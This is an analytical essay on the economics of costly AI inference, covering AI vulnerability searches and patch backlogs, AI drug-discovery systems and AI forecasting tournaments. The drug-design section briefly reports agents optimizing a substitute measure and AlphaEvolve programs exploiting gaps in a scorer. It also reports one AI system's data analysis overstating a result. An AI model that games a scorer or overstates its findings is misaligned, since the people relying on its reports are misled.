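Defenders have to deal with many flaws because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program contains 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 50 flaws lowers that chance only to 92%, fixing 90 lowers it to 40%, and fixing all 100 lowers it to zero. The early fixes therefore achieve little unless the defender can afford to keep going.

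This calculation is too pessimistic if attacker and defender search with similar models, because they will tend to find the same flaws. The 90 that the defender fixes would include most of those the attacker was likely to find. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports some sign of such overlap. Of the flaws Anthropic has published, maintainers had patched 18 before Anthropic reported them. The defender has to search first, though, which is the argument for giving defenders early access to a strong model.

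The head start may be short. AISI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on its security tests. Among these open models, a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither got as far into the simulated network as Opus 4.6. AISI cautions that the results don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview.

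Willison (2026) describes a simple rule: a defender must use more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. He points out that the users of an open-source library can share that expense. If 10,000 companies split a $20,000 search equally, each pays $2. Attackers also gain from a library's popularity, because one flaw gives them many targets, but attackers who compete or hide from each other can't easily pool their budgets.

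Yet each of those companies would rather another paid. Anthropic filled part of the funding gap with its credits and with $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, so the full $100 million in credits would be worth it to society if the searches prevented 0.02% of one year's losses. Anthropic also benefited, since the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and the credits cost the company only the computing needed to honour them.

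### Too many reports to check

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source searches with all Claude models. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Anthropic also has many confirmed flaws that it hasn't reported yet, because it and its partners don't have enough people to do so.

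The backlog is growing. Garrity's late-August figures were 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Over about the next ten weeks, the models added about 11,800 possible flaws, and maintainers patched about 200, one for every 57. By November, there were 60 possible flaws in total for each patch. If each possible flaw cost $400 to find, as in the OpenBSD search, Anthropic had spent about $24,000 on searching for each patched flaw. That figure will fall as maintainers patch more flaws, but a larger search budget wouldn't lower it.

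If an expert needs four hours for each report (a guess), reviewing the remaining 37,966 would take 76 years of full-time work and cost about $23 million at $150 an hour.

The 94% confirmation rate overstates how useful the findings are, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Severity is also in dispute. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and Anthropic's program update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that 62% of them deserved such a rating. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with ranking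 vulnerabilities, but maintainers know their software best and have less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. They may also have reasons to play a flaw down.

Garrity found other discrepancies, including 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the low number of patches and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. In May, Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were recent, it had missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason was weaker by November, although many reports were still new. Overload is the most convincing reason, since several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

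### Patches that cause outages

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies can patch their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November.

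This makes a lot of work for everyone who installs the patches. Microsoft fixed more than 600 vulnerabilities in July, a record at the time according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), and more than 1,200 in November. The November figure was nearly 20 times that of a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

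Most of these fixes probably stop no attack. The same report says that researchers and companies disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and that attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or one in 73. Suppose finding a flaw costs $500 in tokens, sorting it takes four hours of work and patching it takes eight, at $150 an hour. Each flaw then costs $2,300 and removing 73 costs about $168,000, which free tokens would reduce by only about a fifth. That total is small compared with the cost of a major break-in, but a defender who knew in advance which flaw attackers would use could spend only $2,300. Better ranking may therefore be a better use of expensive inference than more searching. In a July survey of more than 80 US security leaders, cited by Help Net Security, 37% said their biggest obstacle was detecting more flaws than they could fix, and only 11% planned to invest next in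 more detection.

Hurried patches can also cause damage. In mid-November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft's email and office services, online banking at JPMorgan Chase and the network of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Security experts told Reuters that the rush to patch was probably a major factor in the recent disruptions. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had been installing since the summer. No evidence links the outages to each other, and the US government said there was no sign of an attack.

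If one emergency patch in 10,000 caused a $100 million outage (both numbers are invented), the expected cost per patch would be $10,000, far more than the cost of finding the flaw. For most flaws, it would then be worth delaying the patch a few days to test it. If attackers are already using the flaw, waiting could easily cost more than the outage.

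## Drug design

According to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), a new drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years to develop. Even a small improvement in a drug's chance of success could therefore pay for a very expensive query. But unlike a software patch, which a company can test in days, a proposed drug can't be checked by running a program, and most proposals that look good in the laboratory fail in people.

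### From a target to an approved drug

Developers usually start with a target, most often a protein that plays a part in a disease. They search for a molecule that binds to the target and changes what it does. They test the molecule on cells and adjust its structure until it is potent, not too toxic and able to reach the right part of the body. Animal tests follow, and then three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

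| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it beat the alternatives? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the three rates gives about 6.4%, so one in 16 drugs that enter human trials gets as far as an application for approval.

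Computing can help at almost every step. Programs search genetic and patient data for targets, propose molecules and predict how tightly they bind. Language models can read far more papers than a person can, which matters because useful facts often go unnoticed in the literature for years. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Researchers understood how it works by 2010 but took another ten years to discover that it can also protect hearing, which follows directly from its known effect. Models can also help plan trials, for example by suggesting which patients a drug would suit.

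### Tokens, simulations and design models

The computing costs of these steps depend on different things. A language model reads, writes code and selects what to try next, and its user pays by the token. A molecular simulation calculates the forces between atoms and follows their movements, so its cost grows with the number of molecules and the time simulated. AlphaEvolve made one kind of force calculation about four times faster for Schrödinger. A specialised design model, trained on molecular data, predicts a molecule's shape or binding without following every movement, so it is expensive to train but comparatively cheap to use.

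*El Agente Fármaco* (2026) combines these tools. A language model breaks a goal written in everyday language into steps, and calls other programs to generate molecules, estimate their properties and find compounds for sale. It stores the results in a database and looks up only those it needs, which keeps the number of tokens it reads from growing with the search. The agent's candidates were chemically different from those of an earlier project led by experts, but had similar predicted binding. All of these scores are computer predictions, so they don't show that any of the molecules would work.

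A large computing budget for drug design may include very little language-model inference. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that an agent uses $20 of tokens to set up a search through a million molecules. A rough estimate of binding takes ten seconds per molecule on a processor core that rents for five cents an hour, so estimates for all of them cost about $140. Detailed simulations of the best 1,000, at ten hours each on a $2-an-hour chip, cost $20,000.

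### What one percentage point is worth

If a drug would be worth $1 billion on approval, an analysis that raises its chance of approval by one percentage point is worth $10 million. A $100,000 query would pay for itself if it raised the chance by 0.01 percentage points.

The $1 billion is a cautious assumption. Cost estimates as high as $2.6 billion per drug normally include failures, and a company with costs that high needs its approved drugs to be worth at least as much. One percentage point would then be worth $26 million. But if approval is eight years away and the company discounts future income by 10% a year, the original $10 million is worth about $4.7 million today.

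The value of an improvement also depends on which trial phase it affects. Raising the phase 2 success rate from 33% to 34% adds only about 0.19 percentage points to the chance of approval for a drug about to enter phase 1, because the drug still has to pass the other phases. That increase is worth $1.9 million before discounting and before the cost of slightly more phase 3 trials. Even so, the gain is many times the price of the query.

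It would be hard to confirm that the analysis had truly raised a drug's chance of success, because one drug's success or failure is almost no evidence of whether its chance was 6.4% or 7.4%. To detect a one-point difference reliably, researchers would need to follow about 10,000 drugs developed with the analysis and 10,000 without it. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, the FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, which at a 6.4% success rate implies that about 800 enter trials annually. At that rate, it would take 25 years for 20,000 drugs to enter trials. If the analysis doubled the success rate, about 330 drugs in each group would be enough, but the results would still take years.

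A buyer therefore can't measure b, the gain from each tenfold rise in spending. The best budget for a $1 billion drug is about $430,000 if b is a tenth of a percentage point, but only about $4,300 if b is a thousandth of a percentage point, in which case a $100,000 query loses money. AISI could measure b on hacking tasks because each attempt produced a result within hours. Drug researchers have to rely on earlier signs of success, such as tests on cells.

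### Co-Scientist's leukemia drugs

In May 2026, Nature published papers on two systems that propose drugs and have had some of their ideas tested in laboratories (Nature Asia, 2026). Both had first appeared in 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Google's Co-Scientist.

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal. Some of its agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise them, using web searches to catch implausible ideas. A ranking agent then runs a tournament of debates between pairs of hypotheses and picks the winners. The results give each hypothesis an Elo rating, like a chess player's. Other agents improve or combine the best ideas, and the new versions enter the tournament. A longer run produces more proposals, debates and revisions.

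The ratings of Co-Scientist's outputs rose throughout its runs on 203 research goals, with no sign of levelling off. But the system's own judge assigned those ratings, so the rise may partly reflect Co-Scientist getting better at producing what that judge rates highly. When experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. If the experts had no preference, each system would average about 2.5, and with only 11 goals so small a lead could easily be chance.

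Laboratory tests are better evidence. For acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists picked five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30, and three of them inhibited leukemia cells. The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this disease. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked, halving the growth of one type of leukemia cell at 10 nanomolar. The non-leukemia control cells needed 18 times that concentration. But two of the other three leukemia cell types needed 5 to 10 times as much as the control cells, so a dose high enough to stop them would probably harm healthy cells too.

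Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one type of leukemia cell, five of them worked better than expected from the individual drugs. Three did in another type, but only two did in both. Experts also selected three of the targets it proposed for liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in organoids, small clusters of lab-grown human liver tissue.

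That any of this would help a patient is still a prediction. Binimetinib, one of the three successful leukemia drugs, stopped most of the leukemia cells at very low doses. But in an earlier phase 2 trial, it had shown limited benefit in heavily pretreated patients whose cancers had a particular kind of mutation. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis of which patients to treat, however, Co-Scientist recommended frail, heavily pretreated ones, on the grounds that the drug avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. That may be a good reason, but the drug had already shown limited benefit in similar patients.

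### Robin and its successor

The other system, Robin, comes from the nonprofit FutureHouse and also analyses the results of testing its proposals. Ghareeb and colleagues asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin read about 550 papers, listed ten possible disease mechanisms and, from these, chose to work on helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It then proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in a tournament. People tested the top five candidates on cells and gave Robin the data.

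One of the five, a laboratory compound called Y-27632, increased the cells' uptake of test beads. Robin suggested measuring which genes the compound affected and proposed more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment already approved in Japan. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, but a person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. A company deciding whether to pay for a trial would want to know which figure is right.

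The laboratory confirmed an effect on a line of eye cells, using beads in place of the natural waste, but didn't test whether ripasudil protects sight. The idea was also fairly close to what scientists already knew, since an earlier paper had shown that Y-27632 helps such cells. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls both systems' hypotheses "largely straightforward".

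Robin's successor, Kosmos, can run for up to 12 hours. In a typical run, its agents read 1,500 papers and write 42,000 lines of code to analyse a dataset, as Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos*. At Fable 5.2's prices, this reading and writing would cost roughly $200 if each paper takes 15,000 tokens and each line of code takes 12. Reasoning and rereading might raise the cost tenfold, to $2,000. Research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that one run did about six months of their own work, which would cost $160,000 at $150 an hour. They also reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to run length, at least up to the longest run tested.

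But experts who checked 102 statements from its reports found that 79% were accurate. Only 58% were accurate among statements that combined several results into an interpretation, which are the ones most likely to suggest a new drug target. If a project depended on three such statements and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were right would be only 19%. Finding the mistake might take months in a laboratory, which would use up what the company had saved on analysis.

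Kosmos mostly analyses existing data, so its findings still need to be tested in experiments before anyone can treat them as drug discoveries. Edison Scientific, which develops Kosmos, has since agreed to deploy it across the research of the drugmaker Incyte, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and Edison Publish AI ‘Scientist’ Systems as Edison Seals Incyte Deal*. Incyte can run the experiments needed to test Kosmos's findings.

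### Isomorphic Labs

Far more money has gone into specialised design models. Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded within Alphabet in 2021, raised $5 billion in November 2026. Its three announced funding rounds total $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

Isomorphic Labs' system, IsoDDE, predicts how a molecule fits a protein and how tightly it binds, so chemists can choose which molecules to make. The company says IsoDDE more than doubles the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, on a difficult benchmark. It also says the system's predictions of binding strength beat physics-based simulation at a fraction of the time and cost.

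新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese news report on the company's first five years, contrasts IsoDDE with conventional screening. A drug company may spend months or years testing a library of 100,000 to a billion compounds, while IsoDDE searches a space of about 10^60 possible molecules in days. It generates candidates and improves them step by step, much as AlphaEvolve improves programs, because examining every molecule would take more than 10^43 years even at a billion a second.

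Outsiders can't test these claims. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* describes IsoDDE as a major advance but reports that scientists who develop open tools have to guess how it works. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology, and 新智元 says that laboratory experiments have confirmed the designed molecules. No human trial had begun when Isomorphic Labs announced its funding, so the molecules' safety and effectiveness in people are still only predicted.

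Dubach notes in *AI can now design drugs in seconds* that drug companies make nearly all of their payments to AI design firms depend on later clinical results. This lets them buy designs before knowing whether they are any good, and they lose little if the drugs fail. Someone who buys $100,000 of tokens, however, pays the full amount even if the analysis is wrong.

### The record in human trials

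As of October 2026, the FDA hadn't approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Even this example is disputed, according to AIAIAI.FYI, because its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Rentosertib, a lung disease drug from Insilico Medicine, had positive results in an early phase 2 trial in 2025, according to Dubach. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics had identified with AI failed to get beyond an early trial.

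Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage later. One would expect this if AI were better at designing molecules than at choosing targets. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be toxic, and phase 1 mainly tests safety. But even a perfect molecule will fail in phase 2 if its target has little to do with the disease. There are too few AI drugs to be sure of this pattern, and companies may also have started with the easier targets.

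With the other rates unchanged, raising phase 1 success from 70% to 90% would raise the overall chance of success from 6.4% to about 8.2%. A smaller gain in phase 2, from 33% to a little over 42%, would have the same effect. Expensive reasoning about which target to choose could therefore be worth more than another improvement in molecule design, but it is also harder to check.

### Can better selection make up for slow experiments?

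The pace of laboratory work soon limits what more computing alone can achieve. For each of Robin's tests, people had to grow the cells until they covered the plate and then wait another seven days. The test itself took about four hours. A model could have proposed 10,000 more drugs in that week, but someone would have had to buy and test them. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) calls physical validation the primary bottleneck in biological discovery.

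The slower and more expensive the experiments, the more it makes sense to spend on choosing which drug candidates to test, provided that the spending improves the success rate. Suppose it costs $100 in tokens to propose a candidate and $5,000 to test it, and one in 20 works. Each success then costs $102,000, and free tokens would save only 2%. But if spending $1,000 on tokens per candidate doubled the success rate to one in ten, each success would cost $60,000. At that success rate, the company could spend up to $5,200 on tokens per candidate before a success cost more than the original $102,000.

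There is little evidence for that condition. Co-Scientist's ratings rise with more computing, but the researchers tested only highly ranked ideas that experts had then picked, so the laboratory results don't show whether longer runs produce better drugs. A direct test would be affordable. A laboratory could test 50 drug proposals from the start of the runs and 50 from the end, without knowing which were which. At $5,000 per proposal, the test would cost $500,000.

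Some recent work supports the reply. In the aptamer project, agents designed short strands of genetic material to bind to chosen targets, and revised the designs over several rounds of laboratory tests. When many strands in one round also bound to the wrong targets, the agents traced the fault to certain patterns in the sequencing data and switched to other families of structures, which restored selectivity. Each experiment was worth more because the agents could learn from its failures. Aptamers are a favorable case, though, since laboratories can make and sequence many at once.

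*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), which tried agents on real industrial projects, is less encouraging. It found that the agents coped with the projects but weren't good enough at reasoning about how a change in a molecule's structure alters its effects, and that the programs that scored their proposals often worked poorly on the companies' data. In some cases an agent responded by optimizing a substitute measure. More computing in those cases would mainly produce molecules that score better on the wrong measure, much as AlphaEvolve produced programs that exploited gaps in a scorer.

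Researchers can study target selection faster in a simulation. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tested nine models on choosing drug targets in 20 artificial populations, with three budgets for experiments, and recorded the cost of inference separately. The right targets are known in advance, so scoring takes hours instead of years. This design could show whether a dollar is better spent on inference or on experiments. But an artificial population contains only the biology its makers put in, and real drugs often fail because of biology nobody knew about.

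Automated laboratories would lower the cost of each test and run more tests at once, though Robin can't yet write instructions precise enough for a laboratory to follow without a person filling in the details. They wouldn't make cells grow much faster, and a phase 3 trial would still take one to four years, because doctors must wait to see how patients fare. Automation should therefore help most with early tests on cells, where a company could soon find out whether expensive inference picks better candidates. It would learn less about the chance of approval, since a drug like binimetinib can do very well on cells and still disappoint in patients.

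## Forecasting and strategic analysis

Companies and governments sometimes stake billions of dollars on one judgement, such as whether to buy a competitor or send a fleet into a disputed strait. Even a million-dollar query would be cheap if it made the right choice noticeably more likely. But a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck, and decision-makers never see what the other option would have brought, so it is hard to tell whether expensive analysis improved the decision.

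Forecasting is the part of this work that researchers can score. Forecasters give probabilities for events with clear outcomes, and over enough events their average scores show who is better. In 2026 the best AI systems became about as accurate as professional forecasters, for a few dollars per question where the cost is known. There is much less evidence that spending thousands of dollars per question would make them more accurate.

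### What five percentage points are worth

Suppose a company can enter one of two markets. One will earn it $10 million and the other nothing, and the company has no idea which is which. If a forecast picks the right market 60% of the time, following it earns $6 million on average. At 65% it earns $6.5 million, so the extra five percentage points are worth $500,000.

They are worth less if the options are closer together. If the worse market would still earn $9 million, the five points are worth only $50,000. They may also be worth nothing if the company already has a strong opinion. Suppose it is 80% sure of the first market, and a forecast that draws on separate evidence and is right 65% of the time picks the second. The probability that the second market is the good one is then

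0.2 × 0.65 / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35) ≈ 32%,

so the company should still enter the first. The forecast can't change the decision unless its accuracy exceeds 80%, and paying to raise it from 60% to 65% would be a waste. Expensive forecasts make most sense for close decisions with a lot at stake.

In the original example, if each tenfold increase in spending added one percentage point of accuracy, the best budget would be about $43,000. The company can't measure that gain from its own decisions. To reliably tell 60% accuracy from 65%, it would need about 3,000 forecasts, 1,500 at each level, which would take about 300 years at ten big decisions a year.

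### Replaying three months of news

*FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) collected scored forecasts much faster by replaying events that had already happened but the models had never seen. Its 330 questions, generated from Al Jazeera articles, cover events between January and March 2026, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister. An agent starts on a simulated December 24, 2025, with about 7 million older news articles. It can search them, submit or revise forecasts, and move on to the next day, which adds that day's articles and the answers to any settled questions. It has no access to the live web, where it could look up what happened.

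For each question, the agent has to propose up to five answers of its own and give each a probability. Its score is 1 for a correct answer given with certainty, 0 for no forecast and −1 for a wrong answer given with certainty. GPT-5.5 did best, and its top answer was right 25% of the time. Several open models scored below zero, which is worse than making no forecasts.

Goel and colleagues then ran GPT-5.5 at all five reasoning settings. Accuracy improved up to the "high" setting, where the model also searched much more, but didn't improve further at the top setting, "xhigh". This resembles GPT 5.4 Pro's result on the GIM puzzles. With reasoning off, the model's accuracy wasn't as bad as its score, which was far below zero because the model assigned poor probabilities to its answers.

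GPT-5.5's final accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9% when it received no new articles after the first day. It still kept revising its forecasts and became more confident, until its score was negative. In another test, it forecast each question separately, one day before the answer came out. It got 31.2% right when it could search freely, about twice the share it got right with only the results of a single search.

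These results mostly support the view that more computation helps when it brings in information the model can use. The improvement in probabilities is a partial exception, since a model can reconsider how sure it is without reading anything new. The same model found more right answers when it worked on one question at a time (the 31.2% result), so the plateau above "high" wasn't the limit of what could be predicted. Its overall score hardly improved, though, because it spread its probabilities badly.

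### Level with the professionals

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probabilities the teams gave to what actually happened. The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer. If the professionals gave an outcome 60%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 49%, and −0.26 means 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's 93.5% of the time.

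Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot. But the tournaments are too small to detect modest differences. The spring comparison covered 99 questions and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it could easily have missed an improvement of a point or two from a larger budget.

In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places by August 20. De Neufville is a human forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing companies. The Cup has only about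 fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and the team comparison is better evidence.

A separate benchmark supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. It argues that the models rely on market prices, that short-term questions reveal little about long-term skill, and that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in Good Judgment's own work for clients. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and admits that its client sample is small. It also cites professional forecasters' large lead over AI on Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by 2026. Its point about short-term questions is stronger, because almost all of the scored forecasts cover events a few months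 away.

How much more accurate AI forecasts can become is unclear. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an article in The Economist, raises the question of whether there are limits that neither people nor AI can pass. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think trained people are already close to the limit on questions such as elections, because so much depends on chance. The 2026 results fit their view, but they also fit the possibility that AI is about to overtake people. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a larger budget can't buy much more accuracy on those questions.

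### A few dollars per question

After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers. The 15 highest-scoring prize winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower-scoring half of the winners spent about $0.50. Developers who spend more may also build better software, so this difference doesn't prove that the spending helped. In its spring 2026 survey, Metaculus found only a weak link between cost and score, which could easily have been due to chance.

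In a more controlled test, Metaculus found that more computation did help. It ran eight models with the same prompt, each in a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version won all eight times. GPT-5.1's score against the other in-house bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Together with FutureSim, this suggests that economizing on reasoning at the low end is a mistake, but it doesn't show that the gains continue at hundreds of dollars per question.

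Commercial forecasts cost somewhat more. Astral Codex Ten asked a FutureSearch system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system worked for five minutes, cited 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance. The forecast cost $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. There is no public figure for what the winners of the Metaculus Cup spent.

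Tournaments give developers little reason to try large budgets. Spending $100 on each of the roughly 300 questions in the spring tournament would have cost $30,000, more than half of a $50,000 prize pool that many developers shared. The bots also had only 90 minutes per question, while the professionals had three days. Hardly anyone has had a reason to test whether a $10,000 forecast is better than an $8 one, so nobody has shown that it is.

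Some developers are working to make forecasts cheaper instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a small model that the company Mantic trained to make forecasts. It is about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and costs a fifteenth as much per forecast. Mantic used it to make 100,000 forecasts of S&P 500 companies' revenue and earnings under 50 scenarios. These would have cost $140,000 at $1.40 each, and about $9,300 at a fifteenth of that price.

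### Do many runs beat one?

Combining a few good systems seems to help. In the spring comparison, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they added weaker bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12. The teams combined systems from different developers, and many of those systems already combined several runs, so the results don't show what a buyer would gain from running one system fifty times. In the spring survey, bots that combined several forecasts did slightly worse than those that didn't, but this difference could also have been chance.

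Averaging removes only the errors that the runs don't share. If each run's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n runs has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging ten runs with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by 18%, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than 20%. Averaging ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it by 63%. A buyer should therefore prefer a few systems that use different models and sources to many copies of the best one.

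Even different models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In FutureSim, the top four models all answered the same 33 of the 330 questions correctly and all failed on the same 229. If their successes had been independent, with the same average accuracy, all four would have been right on fewer than one question and wrong on about 143. Much of the overlap arises because some questions are easier than others. Still, when one model fails on a hard question, a second model will usually fail too.

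Letting agents see each other's forecasts can make those forecasts more alike. When Goel and colleagues showed three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 the group's average forecast, the copies moved towards it, even though the scoring rewarded them for differing from it usefully. The forecasts of copies that worked alone became less similar.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right. On the question about respiratory infections, the forecast from Preseen's system was 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7% and within a human superforecaster's range of 5% to 10%. All three forecasts could rest on the same mistake about medical progress, and nobody will know until 2040.

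### Trading, consulting and government

Trading is the quickest way to turn a better forecast into money. One startup founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. FutureSearch says its system beat the stock market by 25%. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to report their results. Preseen's win in a Metaculus contest on financial questions is better evidence that AI forecasts well in this field.

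Few forecasts on such betting markets justify a large budget, because a trader may be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price moves. If a $5,000 bet has an expected profit of 5%, the forecast is worth $250, which covers an $8 query but not a $1,000 one. For a fund with a $1 billion position, a forecast that raised the return by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 million. Large trading firms therefore have the strongest reason to buy expensive inference, but they also have a strong reason to keep it secret. Astral Codex Ten mentions that the trading firm Jane Street is building its own data center, but this doesn't show that the firm uses the computing power for expensive forecasts.

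In consulting, the startup Principle sells simulations that test hundreds of possible outcomes, from competitors' moves to geopolitical shocks, according to Tech.eu's *Principle wants companies to stop predicting the future — and start simulating it* (2026). In political analysis, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside experts' forecasts. These are documented uses of AI forecasting, but not of very expensive inference. No trading firm, consultancy or government is known to have published what it spent on AI inference for a single decision, so public sources can't establish whether anyone already pays $100,000 for the inference behind one decision.

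A buyer also has to be willing to act on the forecast. Scott Alexander, who argues on Astral Codex Ten that people will trust AI forecasts too little, asked two AI systems how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was, a goal his own movement is working towards. FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. He decided that these systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but a company that reasons this way whenever it dislikes a forecast gets no value from paying for one.

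### Opponents who adapt

Strategy requires forecasts of what will happen if a company or government acts and what will happen if it doesn't. These are harder to score than ordinary forecasts because only one of the two conditions can come true. Mantic made each of its S&P 500 forecasts twice, once assuming a scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't, so half of the 100,000 forecasts can never be checked against events.

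In FutureSim, nothing an agent predicts can change the news, so the test leaves out how competitors and enemies react. The founder who made $2 million on Kalshi said he couldn't repeat it, partly because he had already used his AI to take the easy profits and partly because people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

Better prediction may not help in a direct conflict. Suppose an army can guard only one of two equally important mountain passes, and past attacks suggest a 65% chance that the enemy will come through the northern one. If the enemy can use a similar model to predict that the army will guard the north, it will attack in the south. Against an opponent who can predict its reasoning, the army does best to choose at random, which stops half the attacks however much it spends on analysis. To do better, it would need information that the enemy doesn't know it has, such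 as an intercepted order.

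## Where costly capability is used first and how fast it becomes cheap

In the 2026 cases with published costs, the companies that owned the models had the largest bills. OpenAI ran the agents on Navier–Stokes, and Anthropic searched for the weaknesses in HAWK and AES. These companies can use a model before anyone else can buy it, and they pay less for each run. Their advantage from early access ends on the day of release, but a high price falls gradually and can keep other users out for much longer.

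### Months inside the company

OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, has the clearest dates. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, published the model's scores on December 20, 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI released o3 to customers 117 days later, on April 16, 2025, but not the version that had been tested. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts the released version at 53% on its medium setting, where the tested version had scored 76% or more.

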